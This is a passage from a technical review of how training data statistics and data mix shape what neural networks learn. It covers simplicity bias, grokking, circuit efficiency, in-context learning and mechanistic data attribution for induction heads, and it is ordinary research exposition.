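Lee and colleagues describe moving "from a behavioral to a mechanistic account of influence" as a key direction for future work. They used the BIF to measure how examples affect one another's losses, and recorded the induction scores of attention heads separately. A more direct test would use a head's induction score as the quantity $f$ in the BIF at each checkpoint, then check by retraining whether the examples with the strongest influence at a given stage speed up or delay that head's formation.

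## Controlled training: simple statistics of the data are learned first

The methods in the earlier sections assign influence to individual training examples. But a developmental stage may depend on a property of the whole training set, such as how often one word follows another, and thousands of examples may each contribute a little to that property. Researchers can test this by training networks on artificial data that keep some statistical properties of a real dataset and discard the rest.

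### The order of a statistic

The order of a statistic is the number of input values multiplied together before averaging. For images, the first-order statistics are the mean brightness of each pixel. Second-order statistics are covariances, which measure whether two pixels tend to be bright together. Third- and fourth-order statistics involve three and four values. The mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian distribution, and samples from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of cats look nothing like cats.

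For text, the counterparts are n-gram frequencies, or how often single tokens, pairs of neighbouring tokens and longer runs occur. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that these are moments too. They represent each position in a text by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token there. Multiplying the entry for "the" at position 3 by the entry for "cat" at position 4 gives 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the average of this product is the frequency of that pair at those positions. Their definition also covers pairs of tokens with a gap between them.

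The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that networks learn to use low-order statistics of their data before high-order ones. It differs from the older claim, made in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), that the function a network computes starts as an essentially linear classifier and becomes more complex during training. A model that stays linear throughout training can still come to use higher-order statistics.

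### Training on simplified copies

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made artificial copies of CIFAR-10, which they called clones. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 from the same starting weights on the real photographs and on each clone, and tested each trained network on real photographs throughout training. The table shows how long training on each clone gave the same test accuracy as training on the real photographs.

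| Clone | How the images were made | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Samples from one Gaussian per class, with that class's mean and covariance | About 50 |
| WGAN | Samples from one generative network per class | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | Samples from a diffusion model, labelled by another classifier | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian clone contains no real photographs, so the early gains in accuracy don't require any particular one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and removing one moves the class mean by only about 1/5,000 of that image's distance from the mean. Leave-one-out attribution would therefore give each image in the class a small share of the credit for this stage. It is more useful to explain the gains by the class means and covariances, which the clones show are enough to produce them.

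The experiment separates orders less cleanly above the second. A distribution's non-zero cumulants (moments with the contributions of lower orders taken out) can't stop at the third or fourth order, so the WGAN and cifar5m clones are increasingly realistic but don't add one order at a time. Two networks with equal accuracy may also make different predictions.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same progression in four other architectures, including a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, so random starting weights can't be the whole explanation. In one exception to the usual ranking of the clones, a simple two-layer network eventually did better on real photographs after training on Gaussian images than after training on the more realistic WGAN images.

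### Swapping the statistics of two classes

Belrose and colleagues reversed this design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In their first test, they changed the low-order statistics of one class to match those of another:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the source class, say airplanes, and of the target class, say frogs.
2. Find the linear transformation that gives the airplane images the mean and covariance of the frog images while changing them as little as possible on average.
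3. Apply it to the airplanes and check whether the network labels them as frogs.

Suppose a single pixel has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 across the airplane images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 across the frog images. An airplane value of 0.4 is one standard deviation above the airplane mean, so it becomes 0.7, which is one standard deviation above the frog mean. The full transformation uses matrices to match the covariances between pixels as well.

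The experiments used ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2 models of several sizes, trained for 65,536 steps on five datasets. The models were tested on images from one class that had been edited to match statistics of another, the target class. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class after 1,024 steps. Random guessing would do so 10% of the time, and a network that still recognised the original class would do so less often. A simpler edit, which matched the distribution of each pixel separately, had its greatest effect at around step 512. Both edits became less effective later in training, when the models often assigned fewer than 10% of the edited images to the target class.

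Even at the peak, most of the edited images didn't receive the target label. The transformation also changes third- and higher-order moments, so this test alone can't show that the network was using only means and covariances. The second test helps because it removes higher-order information. Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched chosen low-order statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked first on images with independently sampled pixels, then reached a higher peak on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, early checkpoints classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones.

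Networks also lost much of this ability later in training, so training didn't simply add high-order statistics to a fixed low-order classifier. The decline was small on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits. Model size made little difference to the curves.

### Why low orders might come first

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for a single neuron that separates two equally common classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Suppose its output is $\tanh(\lambda)$, where $\lambda=w\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. With a squared loss, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

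$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tanh\lambda)(1-\tanh^2\lambda)\,x\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[yx]-\mathbb{E}[\lambda x]-\mathbb{E}[y\lambda^2x]+\tfrac43\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3x].$$

Each factor of $\lambda$ contains another factor of the input, so successive terms involve higher-order moments. While the weights are small, $\lambda$ is small and the first term, which equals half the difference between the class means, dominates. As the weights grow, the second term, which depends on the covariances, also contributes.

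Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated inputs, whose variances within a class are 1 and 4. The neuron at first gives both inputs equal weight, then moves towards a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of the less noisy one. In the task that Refinetti and colleagues studied, the quadratic term added no new information, and the fourth-order statistics in the cubic term pushed the neuron towards the best possible classifier. The neuron's decision boundary stayed linear, so it used more of the structure in the data without computing a more complex kind of function.

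For deeper networks, Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument based on a Taylor expansion of the loss around the mean input $\mu$. With one input,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)]=L(\mu)+\frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]+\frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]+\frac{L''''(\mu)}{24}\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]+\cdots$$

If the input is Gaussian with variance 0.04 and all the derivatives equal 1, the second-order term is 0.02 and the fourth-order term is 0.0002. Changing the data's fourth moment would therefore barely change the loss. If training raised the fourth derivative to 100, the fourth-order term would also be 0.02. Belrose and colleagues expect the terms to become important during training roughly in order, from lowest to highest.

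This intuition is not a proof. It assumes that the expansion converges and that the higher derivatives are reasonably small at the start. With many inputs, the number of distinct moments grows exponentially with their order. Belrose and colleagues argue that the moments shrink fast enough to compensate if the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The argument also doesn't predict how long each stage lasts.

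Some evidence suggests that an expansion can't explain the later stages. Refinetti and colleagues note that an expansion in a network's weights stops being a good approximation early in training when the network learns new features, yet cifar5m matched the real data for almost all of training. The WGAN and cifar5m images probably also differ from the photographs in their third- and fourth-order statistics. If the network began to use all of those statistics as soon as the Gaussian clone stopped matching, the other two clones should have stopped matching soon afterwards. They matched for much longer, so perhaps only part of the higher-order structure matters at that point.

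Another explanation depends on the amount of data rather than the training time. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data encoded with the model's help. A complex feature that adds 1,000 bits to the model's description and saves 0.1 bit per example reduces the total length only after 10,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks selected changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted. When a language model sees each text only once, training time and the amount of data increase together, so it is hard to distinguish the two explanations from the order in which the model learns statistics.

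### When the order breaks down

Whether a network learns low-order statistics first also depends on how the statistics in the data are related. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied networks that learn to remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, their network did equally well on CIFAR-10 test images and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss was lower on the CIFAR-10 images than on the Gaussian ones.

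To explain the delay, they analysed a single-neuron denoiser on $d$-dimensional data with structure in only two directions. The data have unusually high variance along one direction, which shows up in the covariance. Along the other, the variance is ordinary but the distribution isn't Gaussian, which shows up only in fourth-order and higher statistics. The overlap $\alpha$ between the neuron's weights and a hidden direction starts at about $1/\sqrt d$. Each step increases it roughly in proportion to $\alpha^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the lowest order at which the neuron can detect the direction. With $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha$ starts at about 0.01, so the first increases are proportional to 0.01 for the covariance and 0.000001 for the fourth-order structure. The number of samples needed is nearly proportional to $d$ for the covariance and at least $d^3$ for the fourth-order structure.

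This gap can disappear if the strengths of the two signals are positively correlated across examples. The neuron can then learn both directions from a number of samples nearly proportional to $d$, if its initial overlaps with the two directions have the same sign. Real images may well have such correlations. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that their theory for isolated fourth-order structure predicts a much longer delay than they saw in the image experiment.

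The neuron may also never learn the higher-order structure. These proofs assume that the weights are rescaled to a fixed length after every step. Bardone and colleagues show that without this rescaling, many common activation functions make the weights shrink towards zero. Wider networks can avoid this problem. A wide two-layer network trained with Adam found the fourth-order direction using activation functions for which a narrow network stayed stuck.

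### From single tokens to longer sequences

Testing high-order statistics in text is difficult because tables of long n-grams become enormous. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, 2024) instead built text clones with simplified transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. With $n$ layers the limit is $2^{n-1}+1$, so two, four and six layers allow interactions among 3, 9 and 33 tokens, which need not be adjacent.

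Rende and colleagues trained the simplified models to predict masked words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They generated the clones by repeatedly masking and resampling words in the original stories. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the originals and tested it on the clones. Its loss on the 3-token clone barely changed after 10,000 steps and its loss on the 9-token clone levelled off after about 30,000, but its loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at step 100,000. The sampling method may have left some unwanted correlations in the clones, but a GPT-style model trained to predict the next token showed the same progression.

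They also linked the number of tokens a statistic involves to particular layers, though only in the simplified architecture. On artificial sequences with four-token interactions, a three-layer model's loss plateaued first at the level of the best two-token approximation, then at that of the best three-token one. The last layer's weights began to change first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. In a two-layer version with all weights starting at zero, the first layer's gradient is initially zero, while the last layer can begin learning immediately.

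In ordinary language models, a return to low-order predictions can have a different cause from the one behind the original stage. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on two kinds of random text, one generated from the single-token frequencies of their training corpus and the other from its token-pair frequencies. The loss on the single-token text reached its early minimum before the loss on the pair text did, and both minima occurred between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, though in smaller models they rose once more late in training.

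At late checkpoints of the largest model, the loss also fell from the start of a sequence to the end, as expected if the model were inferring the frequencies from the sequence itself. The early models didn't improve in this way. This evidence is correlational, but it shows why a behavioural match to pair frequencies isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

The wider progression is very consistent across models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 saved models with n-gram probabilities. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for progressively longer sequences, up to five words. Hoogland and colleagues had found a similar progression in the stages they identified from the LLC.

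Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers and two architectures without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the three architectures' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher. The progression therefore probably depends more on next-word prediction and the data than on attention. However, the researchers didn't manipulate the n-gram frequencies, so the study can't establish that these frequencies caused the stages.

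Lower-order statistics still influence predictions after higher-order ones become important. When Michaelov and colleagues accounted for five-word probabilities, they found that models still gave common words too much probability. Larger Pythia models generally reached the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models reached them later.

### Repeated pairs and induction heads

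Controlled training can also show which statistics a known component needs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures two properties of repeated token pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, completing the pattern "A B ... A". Reliability is the probability that B comes next. If 100 of 1,000 tokens complete the pattern and B follows 30 of them, the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.3.

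They generated artificial text from the pair frequencies of a web corpus, while imposing chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They then trained 60 two-layer GPT-2 models with 50 million weights, one for each combination. Whether induction heads formed depended on both properties, with an approximate boundary at

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

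The boundary reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. The total number of repeated pairs isn't enough to predict the outcome. In two settings, 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair, but only the one with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads. In the other, with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, copying B would be wrong nine times out of ten.

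Because Aoyama and colleagues set these properties themselves, their results are good causal evidence about what data induction heads require, at least in small models trained on text without normal grammar. The requirement is a property of the whole corpus, and many different sets of examples could produce it.

Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads in fully artificial text. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions, no heads formed by the prefix-matching measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures detected partial induction behaviour in some of these models. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when a few words were very common, as in natural language, and words fell into groups with similar continuations.

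The time of formation depends on the training settings too. For models trained on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of updates before induction heads emerge as

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 reduces the predicted number of updates from about 2,800 to 780, but increases the number of tokens from 46 million to 407 million. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and model size added no significant information. Reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads form more gradually, without a significant effect on when they started to form.

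Longer sequences don't always make induction heads form earlier. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which longer sequences delayed their formation on an artificial recall task. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer natural texts help because they provide more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, whereas longer sequences in the recall task mainly add distractors, which make the right earlier token harder to find.

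## Controlled training: how the amount and mix of data select a circuit

A model can fit its training data perfectly by memorising each answer or by computing the answers from a rule, and training accuracy alone is not enough to tell which it does. With artificial tasks, researchers can change the amount or mix of data, retrain the model, and see which mechanism forms.

### Grokking and the circuit behind it

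In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the models couldn't use its digits. In the best-known run, on division with half the table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. This was the first report of this delay, called grokking, which the arithmetic transformer in the ExPLAIND study also showed.

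Training on less data lengthened the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, when the training set covered around 25–30% of the full table of combinations, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ to $a+b$ is approximately a weighted sum of

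$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

over five frequencies $k$. Every term equals 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since with $k=1$ an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They then turned these tests into two measures they could apply throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and it measures how well the circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well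 the network could do by memorising.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore formed over thousands of epochs in which test loss barely changed. Test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised solution. An attribution method that used test loss as its quantity $f$ could miss the data's effect on the circuit while it was forming. Restricted loss would be a better choice, but computing it requires the five frequencies, which are known only after training has finished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the transition will happen.

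The exact circuit depends on the random starting weights and the training settings as well as the data. In networks trained on modular addition, the key frequencies are usually those that were strongest in the starting weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a related "lottery ticket" explanation for two-layer networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier results in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

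### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network abandons a memorised solution, even though it already gets every training example right, because the rule-based circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

1. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, a network can still lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores, which normally requires larger weights.
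2. Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights (the sum of their squares). Training therefore favours efficient circuits, which give high scores for a small norm.
3. A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set. A generalising circuit already handles new examples, so its norm stays the same.
4. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. Below it training favours memorisation, and above it training favours the rule.

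Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.5 per example to reach a given level of confidence, and the generalising circuit needs 800 in total to reach the same level.

| Training examples | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 800 | Memorising |
| 1,600 | 800 | 800 | Neither |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | Generalising |

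Doubling weight decay doubles the penalty in both columns, so the critical size stays at 1,600. Explaining the delay in grokking also requires assuming that the generalising circuit forms more slowly. In a simulation where both circuits formed at the same speed, Varma and colleagues saw no delay.

Looking for individual examples that caused a circuit can therefore be misleading. With 4,000 examples, removing one reduces what memorising requires from 2,000 units to 1,999.5, and the generalising circuit still requires far less. Leave-one-out retraining would assign every example almost no influence on which circuit the model learns. Removing 3,000 examples, however, would reduce what memorising requires to 500 units, and the model would memorise instead.

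Near the critical size, a network could settle on one circuit or mix the two. In the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, multiplying a circuit's output by $w$ requires multiplying its norm by $w^{1/\kappa}$. Take two equally efficient circuits that need a combined output of 10. If $\kappa=1$, the total squared norm is 100 for one circuit alone but $25+25=50$ for an even split, which favours a mixture. If $\kappa=4$, it is about 3.2 for one circuit and 4.5 for the split, so one circuit should take over. The theory therefore allows partial generalisation but doesn't guarantee it.

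### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers, mainly using addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict, to measure the weight norm that memorisation alone requires. They measured the generalising circuit in networks trained on large datasets, after checking that over 95% of the norm of the output scores came from the trigonometric pattern. The weight norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones, with a lot of variation between seeds.

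More surprisingly, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has already grokked would stop generalising if training continued on a small enough subset of the same data, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table and then on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay barely affected this threshold. They also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks. Forgetting usually follows training on something new, but here the only change was the removal of examples.

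Partial generalisation, or semi-grokking, was harder to find. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12–16% of the table). At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and one shown in detail reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. These results show that semi-grokking can happen, but the theory would also have been consistent with finding no cases, so ungrokking is the better test.

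The critical size also isn't a single number. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of around 0.7, while networks that had first learned the full table reached the same accuracy with only 800–1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

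### Rival accounts and replications

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since Power and colleagues saw it without weight decay in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularisation.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm, while test loss is U-shaped. A network with large starting weights can fit the training data quickly, but it generalises only after its weight norm has shrunk to the value where test loss is lowest. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues consider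 this explanation compatible with their theory and see large starting weights as one reason that generalisation is slow.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which don't contain circuits like those Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two circuits are competing. The evidence for competition in modular addition comes from measurements inside the network and from ungrokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reviews other proposed explanations of grokking, including competition between sparse and dense subnetworks and a shift from "lazy" to "rich" learning.

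Recent replications suggest caution about results from single training runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a transformer with about 12,000 weights. Three apparent findings from single seeds, including a hard limit on what the model could learn, disappeared when the researchers used more seeds. The share of the data needed for grokking depended more on the modulus, which sets the number of possible answers, than on how the task combined its operations.

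In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), all 16 networks trained on 25% of the data memorised it, and none generalised within the training budget. With a fixed budget, slow generalisation can be mistaken for a preference for memorisation, so this result doesn't show that the critical dataset size is above 25%. Varma and colleagues obtained full generalisation from 12% of the modular-addition table, but it took about 18 million epochs.

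### The ratio of inferred to stated facts

Once a model has learned the rule for modular addition, more training examples don't give it anything more to store. With factual knowledge, though, a model has to store the facts even if it also learns how to combine them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on two kinds of artificial facts. Stated facts resemble "Ada's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's birthplace is Oslo". Inferred facts combine two of these, as in "Ada's teacher's birthplace is Oslo".

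Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of inferred to stated facts. At a ratio of 7.2, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen inferences had not exceeded 9.2%, and it took about 50 times as long to reach nearly perfect accuracy. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen inferences reached 96.7% before the model finished fitting the training data. When they held the ratio at 9 and increased the number of people and places, the delay in learning unseen inferences, relative to fitting the training data, hardly changed.

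"Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" concludes that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and presents this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. But the same efficiency argument can explain both results. With 1,000 stated facts and 7.2 inferred facts for each one, memorising everything means storing 8,200 facts, whereas a circuit that combines facts stores at most two copies of each stated fact, or 2,000. With 18 inferred facts for each stated fact, memorising means storing 19,000, while the circuit still stores at most 2,000. Doubling the number of stated facts at a fixed ratio doubles the storage for both solutions, so their relative efficiency stays the same. In modular addition, more data increases only the storage that memorising requires.

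To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from an altered input and checked whether the prediction changed. They also decoded intermediate activations as if they were final outputs. In the example above, the lower layers would retrieve Ben and the upper layers would use Ben to look up Oslo. The intermediate answer was present from the start of grokking, but its effect on the prediction was very weak at first and grew substantially, so the second step formed late. They traced this circuit at a ratio of 9, so the evidence that other ratios favour the same circuit is behavioural.

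The circuit also explains why the models never learned to combine stated facts that were not part of any inferred fact during training, even after two million training steps. The second step of the inference requires a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and nothing in training had led the model to store one there. Sharing weights between layers, which should make a second copy unnecessary, improved generalisation on this task. In a task that compares two people's ages, the model retrieves both facts in parallel from the lower layers, and it did generalise to facts it had seen only by themselves. This is a fairly complete joint explanation, since it connects how a fact was used in the training data to where the model stored it and what the model could then do with it.

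### Repetition, rare classes and task diversity

Data can also determine whether a model stores information in its weights or reads it from the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by one to classify. Each character's label stayed the same throughout training, so a model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be classified appeared three times among the first eight, so a model could also copy its label from the context. To test in-context learning, they used new characters with randomly assigned labels.

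A higher proportion of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less memorisation. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, with the proportion of bursty sequences fixed at 90%, had the same effect. Increasing the number to 12,800 strengthened the effect further, but Chan and colleagues made the extra classes by rotating and reflecting characters. This gave some symmetrical characters several labels, which also encourages in-context learning.

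The two abilities coexisted when a few classes were common and most were rare, with a skew close to that of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights failed to learn in context from the same data, so learning in context also depended on the architecture. These tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show which circuit read the labels. Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on repeated token pairs provide more direct evidence because they measured induction heads.

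*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of different training tasks. Each task was a linear rule with eight coefficients, which the model had to infer from up to 16 noisy examples. A model that memorises its training tasks should predict with a weighted average of those rules, while ridge regression, a general method, estimates a new rule from the examples. For instance, if the rules had one coefficient and the model had memorised slopes of 1 and 3, it would predict a slope near 3 when given examples from a line of slope 5. Ridge regression would predict a slope close to 5.

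The switch occurred between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Below this threshold, training on more sequences per task brought the model's predictions closer to those of the memorising method. Above it, the extra sequences brought them closer to those of ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. More data can therefore have opposite effects depending on its diversity. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which is consistent with the efficiency argument.

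Below the threshold, models first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, so they learned the general solution before the memorised one, the reverse of grokking. Raventós and colleagues did not study the mechanism, but they found that models trained on many tasks lie in the same low-loss region of weight space as models trained on unlimited tasks, while high loss separates both groups from models trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks. This supports the idea of two distinct solutions but does not identify the circuit behind either.

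### Sentences that teach a grammatical rule

Both competing solutions can also be general rules. English speakers turn "The dog who can't swim will bark" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, "will". A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary and produce "Can't the dog who swim will bark?" In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers only on questions for which both rules give the right answer, then tested them on sentences for which the rules disagree.

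The training data also included statements that the model had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who can't swim" above, the models failed to learn the correct rule in all 50 random seeds, but when all of them had one, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. The statements therefore determined how the models formed questions, and an attribution method that looked only for training examples similar to the test question could easily miss them.

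With a mixture of sentence types, some seeds led to one rule and some to the other, while many runs kept switching between them. Whatever the mixture, every run with stable behaviour ended at either 100% or 0% on the test, although all of them answered ordinary questions perfectly. The data changed the probability of each rule and the seed determined which one a run learned, which is a good reason to study how data affects a distribution of trained models rather than a single one. Models memorised patterns when the data had few distinct sentence structures and reliably learned a rule when it had many, but training was unstable in between. The tests identify the rule only from the model's predictions, so they don't show how the network implements it.

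### From whole datasets to examples and natural text

Like the induction-head experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, these studies show the causal effect of the dataset as a whole, but they don't identify the examples responsible, because each intervention changed thousands at once. In modular addition there may be no such examples, because many different subsets of the table lead to the same family of circuits. For the grammar task, one could look for the responsible examples by removing particular copied sentences and retraining with several seeds for each removal.

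The controlled variables are hard to define for natural text. For example, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so there may be no sharp switch between two of them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reported that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines whether something similar happens in language-model pretraining and proposes a way to monitor the change from memorisation to generalisation without a test set.

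The ratio of inferred to stated facts may be the easiest of these variables to measure in real data, because one can count both kinds of fact for each relation. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) uses data augmentation to apply this ratio to real-world questions that require several facts. It cites thresholds of about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for faster generalisation in GPT-2-style models, but notes that these thresholds are approximate and depend on the architecture.

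## Retraining experiments: the data behind induction heads

Chen and colleagues developed mechanistic data attribution (MDA) to find the texts in an ordinary corpus that are responsible for a circuit. They estimate how much each of about a million natural training samples affects one attention head, then retrain the model with the top-ranked samples removed or repeated.

### How the method works

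1. Find the head and the period in which it forms. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues track the prefix-matching score and look for the steps in which it climbs from about 0.1 to 0.4 or 0.5.
2. Select the weights that belong to the head. An induction head has query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, and value and output matrices, which determine what it copies. For a previous-token head, they use only the query and key matrices.
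3. Choose a probe, a differentiable measure of how well the head does its job. The previous-token probe is the average attention to the preceding token in random text. The induction probe uses blocks of random tokens that repeat. At each position, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token that an induction rule would copy.
4. Score each training sample $z$ by
$$\mathcal{I}_h(z)=-\nabla_h f(\theta)^\top\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h L(z,\theta),$$
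where $f$ is the probe, $\nabla_h$ is the gradient with respect to the head's own weights, and $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC curvature for those weights. Then rank the samples.

This score differs from an ordinary influence score in that it measures the effect on the probe instead of a test loss, and counts only effects through the head. A positive score means that more training on $z$ should strengthen the head. Suppose a head has a single weight, the probe's gradient is 2, the sample's loss gradient is −3 and the curvature is 6. The score is then $-2\times(-3)/6=1$. It is positive because training on the sample raises the weight, and a higher weight helps the head copy.

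Chen and colleagues also adapt the curvature to attention. They fit one curvature block to the query and key matrices together, because a head's attention depends on the product of its queries and keys, and treating the matrices as unrelated would miss their strongest interaction. They fit separate blocks to the value and output matrices and add the three resulting scores.

Chen and colleagues compute the scores while the induction heads are still forming. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss this kind of event, so retraining tests matter more for these scores than for most.

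### Deleting and repeating the top samples

Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models with the official settings and data order. They scored every sample in the window. The table gives the settings for induction heads.

| Model | Steps scored | Samples scored | Samples repeated | Step at which the copies went in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 900 |
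| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) | 600 |

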